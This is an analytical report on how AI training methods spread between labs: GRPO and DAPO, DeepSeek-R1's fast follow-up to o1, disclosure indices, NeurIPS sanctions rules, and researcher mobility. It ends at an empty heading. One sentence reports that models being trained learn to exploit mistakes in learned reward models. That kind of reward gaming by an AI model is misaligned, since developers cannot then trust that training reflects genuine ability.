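The algorithm compares a model's answers to the same question with one another:

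1. The model writes several answers to a question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how much they vary. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
5. Training makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of answers with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage.

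In symbols, if answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) ÷ (standard deviation of all r)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight values sum to zero.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
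|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success on a hard question gets a strong push, while a question that the model always answers correctly teaches it nothing.

Two methods keep the model from changing too abruptly. *Clipping* limits how far one update can raise or lower the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces. The other method is a penalty that grows the more the model differs from an earlier copy of itself.

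The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), dates from 2017. It trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward, and judges each answer against that prediction. GRPO replaces the second model with the group's average, which saves a lot of memory. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but did nearly as well after careful tuning. A rival that had never heard of GRPO could probably have achieved similar results using PPO, with more memory and tuning.

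### What DeepSeek got from it

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from its general language model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without giving it worked examples to imitate. It rewarded the model using simple rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was set out in the required format.

According to the current version of *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% before this training to 77.9% after it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and went back to check its own steps more often, though nobody had shown it how.

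R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The finished R1 went through further stages of training to correct this, and scored 79.8% on the same examination, compared with the 79.2% OpenAI had reported for o1. On the 2025 examination, whose questions were newer than R1's training data, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%, so having seen the answers does not fully explain R1's result.

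DeepSeek puts the cost of the reinforcement learning and related data at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That is less than a fifth of Cottier's estimate for the final training run of OPT-175B. But it excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the recipe was of little use without a strong base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME. The gains appeared in models with 32 billion parameters or more.

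### What the published recipe left out

Other developers had trouble reproducing R1. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong reported that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 30 on the 2024 AIME after training with plain GRPO. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. The team suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details from its paper, and tried to find replacements for them.

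| Change, each added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cuts off | 36 |
| Allow larger increases in probability | 38 |
| Penalize excessive length gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Drop questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the team added the changes, but the reasons for the gains are simple. An answer that reaches the length limit normally counts as wrong, so the model is penalized for sound reasoning that ran long. Plain GRPO averages over each answer before it averages over the group, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer, and long stretches of gibberish are penalized too little. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group takes up space in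 the training batch without contributing anything, so the team kept sampling until it had a full batch of mixed groups.

The change to clipping is the most revealing. With the usual limit of 0.2, one update can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, while one already at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. As a result, the model concentrates on the outputs it already favors and stops exploring others. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged.

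DeepSeek had run into the same problem. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* credits a DeepSeek researcher with proposing a much looser limit. It states that the limit was 10 in the first stage of training R1 and that a low value can hurt performance. With a limit of 10, the probability of the token in the example could rise to 0.11. ByteDance and its partners seem to have found the problem independently and fixed it differently, at most about two months after DeepSeek's first paper.

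This is a rare measurement of how much undisclosed know-how matters. A capable team without it first fell 17 points short of DeepSeek, then passed DeepSeek's score after a couple of months' work, using half as many training steps. But the team would have needed longer without the resources of one of China's largest technology companies and the knowledge, from R1, that simply rewarding right answers would work.

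### What is public in 2026

The missing details soon became public. The DAPO team released its code and a set of 17,000 problems. By October 2025, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a paper on teaching reasoning through mathematics, was using the DAPO version of the algorithm as its starting point. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites other open recipes, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and Polaris.

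*Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites versions of GRPO that organise answers as a tree, add guidance for the model, work in several layers or control how varied the answers are. One of the cited papers, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, dates from July 2025. The number of variants shows that many groups can now work on the method, though not that all of the variants are improvements.

DeepSeek itself has also disclosed more. The current paper covers the training settings, the kinds and numbers of problems, the costs and the approaches that failed. It is still incomplete, with the placeholder "xxx" where the address of the training data should be. None of this literature shows how OpenAI trained o1, or whether the companies that keep their methods secret use anything similar.

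### Why the follow-up to o1 was so quick

Four months is a short time to match a new kind of model. Earlier papers, the knowledge that such a model was possible, independent discovery, and a leak or distillation could explain this speed, alone or in combination.

Earlier papers gave DeepSeek its tools, so it did not need to learn about reinforcement learning from OpenAI. GRPO had been public for seven months when o1 appeared, and at least eight of the 11 people who wrote *DeepSeekMath* became core contributors to R1. But if the papers had been enough, somebody might have built R1 sooner. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* differed from R1-Zero's in important ways. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained model, whereas R1-Zero used fixed rules. DeepSeek later avoided trained reward models for reasoning because the model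 being trained learns to exploit their mistakes.

DeepSeek also lacked a strong enough base model until late 2024. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December and R1 the following month, and the main run for R1-Zero took only about 198 hours. So the timing of R1 may have depended more on when V3 was finished than on anything OpenAI announced.

The existence proof would explain why several companies released reasoning models at about the same time. Alibaba's preview came out before the end of 2024, and DeepSeek and Moonshot followed in January 2025. Similarly, the formula for GRPO was public almost a year before R1 was released, but people learned only later that the algorithm was worth using. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to the algorithm's efficiency and to the success of R1.

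Rivals learn little from news of a success about how to repeat it, as DeepSeek's failures show. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a form of tree search inspired by the game-playing program AlphaGo, but neither worked well enough at scale. A company with a stolen copy of OpenAI's recipe would presumably have skipped these attempts, unless the recipe included them. But the existence proof may not explain the cluster of releases, which would also have occurred if several companies had acquired good base models at around the same time.

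One experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* could help settle whether DeepSeek made the discovery independently. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, with reinforcement learning alone. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek's sentence about the timing could mean that the experiment took place before o1 came out, in which case DeepSeek had the central idea working before OpenAI announced it. It could also mean only that the base model was older than o1. In that case, the experiment shows that the method works on a model that had not been trained on o1's output, but not that DeepSeek thought of the method unprompted. The stated purpose, keeping the base model free of reasoning data from other systems, fits the second reading better. Even if the first reading is correct,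 the small model's 22.3% is far below R1's score.

Distillation is a serious possibility because it works well. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that its own models had generated, and the model scored 72.6% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning on the same base model gave only 47%. At that size, a follower would gain much more from a stronger model's reasoning than from knowing how to do the reinforcement learning.

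DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding such text on purpose. It also says V3's knowledge ends in July 2024. If so, those answers came from models older than o1. They could have made V3 a better starting point, but they would not have contained o1's reasoning, which OpenAI hid from its users in any case. OpenAI's allegations of distillation belong with the evidence on theft. DeepSeek's statements describe its own conduct, and outsiders can't check them against the training data.

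The timeline can't exclude a leak of the method either. One sentence from an OpenAI employee, saying that rewarding correct final answers was enough, might have saved DeepSeek months without leaving a trace in the published paper. But a leak is not necessary to explain the result. DeepSeek had the algorithm, a strong base model and the news that the approach worked, and its account of false starts reads like that of a team working out the method on its own.

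The companies hold better evidence in their private records. Dated code and training logs from before September 2024 would show whether DeepSeek had developed its method before OpenAI released o1. Records of when managers moved chips and staff to reasoning would show how much they were reacting to o1. To detect a leak, an investigator would look for arbitrary choices that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's recipes share, such as an odd setting or a mistake. Distillation would show up in OpenAI's records of who bought large numbers of its models' answers.

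On the published record, earlier papers and the existence proof explain most of the speed, and V3's arrival probably explains the date. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to contain ideas. To withhold GRPO from o1's rivals, a government would have had to stop a Chinese company from publishing a memory-saving technique in February 2024, based on a five-point gain in a small model.

### What two famous cases cannot show

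Both cases are famous because the technology spread. Outsiders can't write the history of a valuable method that a laboratory found three years ago and has kept secret, or of a theft that nobody noticed. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they did not seem to have played a part, though he acknowledged that a fully successful theft would go undetected. The two cases therefore can't provide even a rough estimate of the leak rate that the formula for exclusivity requires.

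Both cases also involve ideas, "make the model much larger" and "reward it for right answers", that are simple enough for news of their success to reveal much of the method. A trick that makes training 20% cheaper produces no such news. DAPO's changes are closer to such a trick, and a strong team found them quickly, but it was looking for them because DeepSeek had published a score to aim at.

The dates are also biased because they count from publication rather than discovery. Cottier thinks OpenAI finished training GPT-3 about seven months before it published the paper. If so, DeepMind's Gopher came about 14 months after GPT-3 was trained, and OpenAI's real lead was twice as long as the usual dates suggest. OpenAI must also have had the method behind o1 for some time before September 2024. An unbiased estimate would need a list of everything a laboratory discovered in a given year, including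 what it still keeps secret, and the date each rival first used each method.

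## What publication records show about open papers and conferences

GPT-3 and the reasoning models are two cases that became famous. Counts of papers, code releases and company disclosures cover many more developers, including those whose methods nobody copied. But a count of papers doesn't show whether a laboratory is keeping secrets or has discovered nothing.

### Papers and code

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure whether companies share less than universities. They took a random sample of 565 papers from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's main annual meetings, and found 94 that presented a new model. For each of these, they recorded the fraction of authors who worked in industry and whether the model's code was available. The code was available for 69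 of the 94, or 73%.

They then fitted a logistic regression that allowed for the year and the number of authors:

log(odds of releasing code) = −1.52 × (industry fraction of authors) + other terms

Since e^−1.52 is about 0.22, the odds of releasing code for a paper written entirely by industry researchers are 22% of the odds for an entirely academic one. Academic teams released their code 81% of the time, or odds of 4.4 to 1, so the odds for industry teams are 0.96 to 1, a release rate of 49%. The study describes the result as "32% less likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative reduction of 40%.

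With only 94 papers, the estimate is very imprecise. If the academic rate is held at 81%, the 95% confidence interval for the industry rate runs from 19% to 80%. The 565 papers also include only work that was submitted, not methods that companies kept to themselves, so the study probably understates how much more companies withhold than academics do.

The same regression found code release becoming more common. The odds of release in 2021, the last year in the data, were about eight times those in the earliest year. Besiroglu and colleagues list several reasons for companies to share their work: a reputation for good research attracts recruits and investors, competitors cannot patent a published method, and outsiders who adopt a company's tools help to test and improve them. Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied it more than tripled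 between 2019 and 2021, to 65, which gave Google research it did not pay for.

Industry papers also cover different subjects from academic ones. In language research, Besiroglu and colleagues found that prominent industry papers often dealt with splitting a training run across many chips, saving memory and keeping the run stable, topics that were mostly absent from the top academic papers. Developers need this knowledge to train large models. Universities could not easily replace these papers if companies stopped publishing, because few universities train large models. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the most compute-intensive models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s.

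The newer AI companies publish very little in the scientific literature. A preprint by John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, examined all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. His team found 2,077 papers and preprints on which a company researcher was first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. 许 (2026) reports these results in a Chinese news article, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper").

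These figures overstate how little AI companies publish, because the team did not count blog posts or company technical reports, which many AI firms prefer to journals. They also leave out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded. But the commercial explanation that Xu relays from Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas is plausible. A drug company can patent a finding and then publish it, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Another researcher, Mohamed Abdalla, notes that Google patented parts of the transformer but nobody paid Google to use it.

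### What developers disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures company disclosure more broadly. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much compute it used for its flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition.

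| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies prepared for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six |

Much of this rise and fall comes from changes in method rather than from companies becoming more open and then more secretive. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to fill in a report, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. They also added four companies, which scored 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba), 14 (xAI) and 14 (Midjourney). Without these four, the 2025 mean would be about 49, and the fall from 58 would be roughly half as large.

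Some of the decline does look real. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven scored lower in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. That figure does not depend on the wording of the indicators, though the researchers approached a somewhat different set of companies in 2025.

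Few of the indicators concern algorithmic insights. Three cover training methods: whether the company names every stage of development, explains what each stage trains the model to do, and releases code for training and running it. Three more cover how the company processes data, and two cover the model's basic properties and architecture. The other 92 include water use, whistleblower protection and government customers. A company could fully describe a valuable new training method and gain only a few points. IBM scored 95 and DeepSeek scored 32, although DeepSeek's paper on R1 outlined a working method that rivals could use, and its disclosures were more useful than IBM's for learning how to train a reasoning model.

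Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on the four indicators about the model itself, one of which covers its size, components and architecture. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training settings in 2020 but now discloses much less of this basic information.

Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports a similar finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that the most advanced models are now the least transparent. Stanford researchers also help produce the transparency index, so the two findings may rest on the same evidence.

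### Rules on publishing

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on research papers. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, mentions a six-month embargo on some papers and a rule requiring multiple approvals. The embargo applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so it describes the rules as employees experienced them.

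A six-month embargo may not be a change from what DeepMind was already doing. In a study of GPT-3, Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner than it did. An embargo also gives a moderate lead. If methods improve threefold a year and rivals learn of them only from papers, withholding every improvement for six months gives an efficiency advantage of √3, or about 1.7x. At tenfold a year, the advantage is 3.2x. Rivals may not need to wait for the paper, since DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1.

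The approvals may matter more than the embargo, because an embargo only delays a paper. A researcher who has to persuade several colleagues to approve publication may give up or never write the paper, and no count of publications will include it.

Much less is public about the internal rules at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developers, though their releases give some indication. Among the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but held the bottom two places in 2025. DeepSeek, by contrast, disclosed more in its expanded paper on R1. But a company's general openness is a poor guide to how it treats any single method. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download model weights, yet Wan and colleagues gave them an average score of 30.

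The companies are now cautious about research by others, too. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models can publish. The concern has some basis, because an evaluator with deep access could learn and reveal something about how a model works. But governments and the public depend on evaluators to find out which models are dangerous. A regime that required companies to guard their methods more closely would also give them a better reason to restrict what evaluators reveal.

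### Methods from Chinese laboratories

American companies also use training methods published by Chinese developers, although discussion of AI leaks in the United States usually assumes that ideas flow the other way. Reinforcement learning provides clear examples. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, researchers at Salesforce, an American software company, trained with DAPO, the Chinese team's improved version of DeepSeek's algorithm. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by a team that included researchers at Meta, compares several published training objectives and adopts one from MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai. Its recipe also leaves out questions on which a model's answers are all right or all wrong, as DAPO does.

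Both are research papers, and neither shows what American companies put into their commercial models. The public evidence on that is mostly testimony. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, says innovations from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen models have changed industry practices. He does not name a method or a company that adopted one.

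Evidence of this kind will always be easier to find for open developers. When DeepSeek borrows an idea, its paper is likely to cite the source. OpenAI could be using a DeepSeek technique in every model it sells, and outsiders could not tell because OpenAI does not describe its training in that detail. The published record therefore probably understates how much American companies take from Chinese papers, and thus how much they would lose if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing. An American restriction on publication could not prevent Chinese laboratories from stopping and might lead them to do so.

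### Conferences

NeurIPS makes its accepted papers free to read online, so nobody has to attend to learn what is in them. People also go to discuss the latest work and to recruit, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026), a Reuters story. An author who meets a reader can explain which settings mattered and what failed, details that papers tend to omit. DeepSeek and the DAPO team seem to have solved the same clipping problem separately, and a conversation might have spared the DAPO team some of that work. Nobody records such conversations, so there is no measure of how much know-how people share in them.

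China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented at the conference in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China.

In March 2026 NeurIPS came close to excluding some Chinese institutions. The California foundation that runs the conference has to comply with US sanctions, and on 23 March it released a handbook for authors that barred submissions from sanctioned institutions. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, in Global Times, reproduces the wording, which referred only to the list of Specially Designated Nationals and anyone affiliated with a name on it. But the handbook linked to a government search tool that covers many more restrictions, and readers concluded that the ban applied to Chinese technology companies such as Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and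 the image-recognition firm Megvii.

On 25 March, the China Computer Federation called on researchers to boycott NeurIPS by neither submitting nor reviewing papers, and threatened to remove it from its list of recommended conferences. Caixin Global (2026) reported that some senior researchers resigned from their roles. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, stopped funding travel to the conference and announced that it would not count papers accepted there in 2026 when it assesses researchers.

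NeurIPS backed down the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised, and denied ever intending to go beyond its legal obligations. It replaced the link with one to the narrower list, a change that The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, also described. The Wire China says that list is aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

The boycott continued after the apology, although the American restriction had lasted only four days. In April CAST still refused to count NeurIPS papers. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because they feared for their careers. Chinese scientific bodies had also begun asking the organisers of domestic conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

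Even if NeurIPS had kept the rule, it would have been poorly suited to containing AI, because it restricted who could submit papers, not who could read them. Huawei's engineers could still have studied every paper from Google, and Google's engineers would have seen fewer from Huawei. The rule would have kept Huawei's staff out of some conversations, but they could have had similar ones at other meetings.

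Visa rules and official suspicion also affect which researchers meet. NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 meeting for Sydney in December, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris, so authors who can't get an American visa have two other places to go. Individual researchers' caution is harder to get around. Mengye Ren of New York University, the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should give a talk at a Chinese university. According to the same article, scientists in the United States also point to the legacy of the China Initiative, a US programme against economic espionage that came to target mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

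Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that collaboration on AI between Chinese and American researchers peaked in 2019. Chinese developers still caught up with OpenAI's o1 after the decline. More collaboration might have helped them catch up sooner, but they were evidently able to learn from published work without it.

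Collaboration and study abroad transfer skills that papers do not. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that his department now finds it very hard to attract any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. If the same is true of other departments, American restrictions have slowed the movement of trained people more than the movement of papers.

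## What career records show about researchers who change employers

Author lists show where a researcher worked when a paper came out, and professional networking sites list job titles and dates. Neither shows what researchers knew when they left one job or what they told colleagues at the next. Records of moves are therefore only indirect evidence of how ideas spread, although they cover far more people than any case study.

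### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications, for the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex records the institutions named on each author's papers by year, which gives a rough career history. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution adds two later papers.

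| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Names | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 197 of the 201 authors (98%) had been at a Chinese institution at some point. A shorter version, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), gives the figure as 89%, which looks like a mistake. Of the 49 authors with American experience, 31 had spent only one year in the United States.

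Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States has two problems. China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through American institutions, and other researchers train at those institutions and then leave.

The data support the first conclusion much better than the second. Zegart and Johnston started with people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, so naturally most of them ended up in China. Their sample would leave out Chinese researchers who trained in the United States and stayed to work for American companies.

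In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) measured retention by following 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share going to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even a small share can matter, since one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi k1.5.

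The DeepSeek study also has a problem with names, because OpenAlex uses software to decide which papers belong to the same person and many people share a name. The study's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer, a charity for infants and toddlers, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. It describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved between China and the United States several times, though published accounts of his life place his education and career in China. It also counts a Minghua Zhang as having spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where a climate scientist of that name is a professor.

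These look like different people merged into one profile. Such errors would make the share of authors with American experience too high. They would also inflate those authors' citation counts, so the study's finding that the US-affiliated group is the most accomplished may be partly an artefact. OpenAlex also misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing, which pushes the share down. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1 held a degree from outside China.

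Of the 65 American institutions on Zegart and Johnston's list, only Google builds leading language models, and just one DeepSeek author is linked to it. Zegart and Johnston do not discuss this detail, but it is the most useful part of their study for the question of leaks. If the list is roughly right, what DeepSeek's staff learned in America came mainly from universities, whose researchers mostly intend to publish. The study offers almost no evidence that people carried secrets from an American AI company to DeepSeek.

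### Where leading researchers work

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* is the source of the widely quoted figure that 47% of the world's top AI researchers come from China. The figure describes authors at NeurIPS 2022, classified by where they earned their first degrees. The best recent successor is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026). According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), it covers 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the total.

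| NeurIPS authors | First degree from China | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

The 2019 row comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the other two come from reports on the Carnegie study, including The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The rows are not perfectly comparable. Sheehan and Zhuang's 2022 figures are 28% working in China and 42% in the United States, so part of the later American decline may depend on the choice of baseline.

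The Economist found a similar shift in a separate sample of almost 4,000 authors from 2025, so the direction of the change is fairly clear. Of these authors, 37% worked at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones. Among authors with a Chinese first degree, the share working in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Some had returned from abroad, but three-fifths of Chinese graduates in the sample had stayed in China for further study. Ma attributes the shift to a stronger domestic industry, with pay now close to Silicon Valley levels, and to obstacles to entering the United States.

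A researcher who spends a whole career in China has no American employer's secrets to pass on. If the trend continues, migration will probably matter less as a way for American methods to reach Chinese companies. Independent rediscovery would then probably matter more, because China has more people capable of it.

But these trackers count people who publish, and AI companies publish less than they used to. The Economist notes that American talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive laboratories, while Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion. The researchers who know the most valuable unpublished methods are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data. The Economist also looked at 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

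### Moves between companies

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to study moves between companies. They classified a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They counted one move from one company to another whenever someone left such a job for a different parent company. They built separate networks of these moves for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia for each year from 2010 to 2022.

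To measure how central a company is, they used PageRank, a method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A company scores highly when it attracts workers from other companies with high scores:

score of company i = 0.15/N + 0.85 × sum over all j of (score of j × share of j's leavers who join i)

N is the number of companies. If 40 of the 100 AI workers who leave company A in a year join company B, A passes 0.85 × 0.4 = 34% of its score to B. A company can therefore rank highly by hiring a few people from high-scoring companies.

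AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of employers by number of hires took 55.8% of AI job moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Even so, the companies at the centre of the hiring network changed often. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the most central tenth stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs.

Li and colleagues also found that central companies became more valuable. A rise of one standard deviation in the network score was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly, the market value of a company's shares and debt) the following year, after controlling for assets and workforce size. In a second test, companies whose rank had jumped were worth about 10% more in the years after the jump than matched companies whose rank had not. The evidence for higher earnings was weaker in both tests.

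The study shows only that people moved, so this result does not establish the value of the knowledge they brought. A company with good prospects attracts both researchers and investors, and a company that is good at hiring may also be good at inventing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that financial results do not directly measure knowledge transfer. They suggest linking workers' earlier experience to their new employers' later patents and products.

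The study provides little evidence about the companies in this debate. It covers only listed companies, which excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so it would not count a researcher's move from Google to OpenAI in 2021. It also leaves out moves between the three regions.

### Learning by hiring

Economists and management researchers have traced ideas more successfully in industries that patent a lot, because patents cite earlier patents. *Learning by hiring* means that a company acquires knowledge by recruiting someone who gained it elsewhere. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied semiconductor engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. They found that knowledge was more likely to move with an engineer when the engineer's expertise was far from what the new employer already knew, and when the employer relied less on its own earlier technology.

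A company might cite a new engineer's old patents simply because it was already working on the same problem, which may also be why it hired the engineer. Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, dealt with this by comparing changes over time. They took patents that inventors had obtained before changing employers and matched each with a similar patent whose inventor had not joined the hiring company. Then they compared how often the hiring company cited each patent before and after the move:

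effect of hiring = change for the recruit's patents − change for the matched patents

They estimate that hiring increased the company's use of a recruit's earlier inventions by about 219%, more than tripling it. Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work. Their role remained large over time, although one might expect colleagues to take over the ideas once they had learned them. A company that hires a researcher evidently gets some ideas it can spread among its staff and others that stay largely with the recruit.

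Patents are public, so the hiring companies could have read these inventions without hiring anyone. They used them much more after hiring the inventors, which suggests that a written method is worth more to a company that employs its inventor. The DAPO team's trouble with DeepSeek's published recipe fits this. But patents are limited evidence about secrets, because a company using a rival's unpublished method has every reason not to cite it in a public document. AI researchers also rely much less on patents than chip engineers do.

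### What non-compete law does to moves

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for some period after leaving. If such agreements reduce moves between employers, they may also reduce leaks. Comparing states that enforce them with states that do not is an unreliable way to measure their effect, because the states differ in many other ways.

Michigan provided a better test. It had long refused to enforce non-competes, but in 1985 it passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident, and employers could then enforce them. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to see when inventors changed employers, and compared Michigan with states that still refused enforcement. Michigan's inventors became less mobile by comparison. The effect was stronger for inventors who had skills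 specific to their employer or worked in narrow technical fields. A specialist in one stage of language-model training seems to fit both descriptions, though the evidence concerns inventors in a car-making state in the 1980s.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all employee non-competes since 1872. Since 2024 it has also treated them as void regardless of where they were signed. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed jobs more often in California than in computer clusters elsewhere. It found no such difference in other industries, so the law may allow mobility but not be enough to cause it.

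Neither study measured leaks. If half of all leaks come from people changing jobs, and non-competes cut those moves by a tenth, the leak rate falls by 5%. In the starting case used earlier to calculate how long a secret lasts, that raises average exclusivity from 8 months to 8.14, a gain of about four days. A much stricter rule would have a larger effect, but it would also stop laboratories from hiring each other's staff and keep people from leaving to start companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

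### What a departing researcher may take

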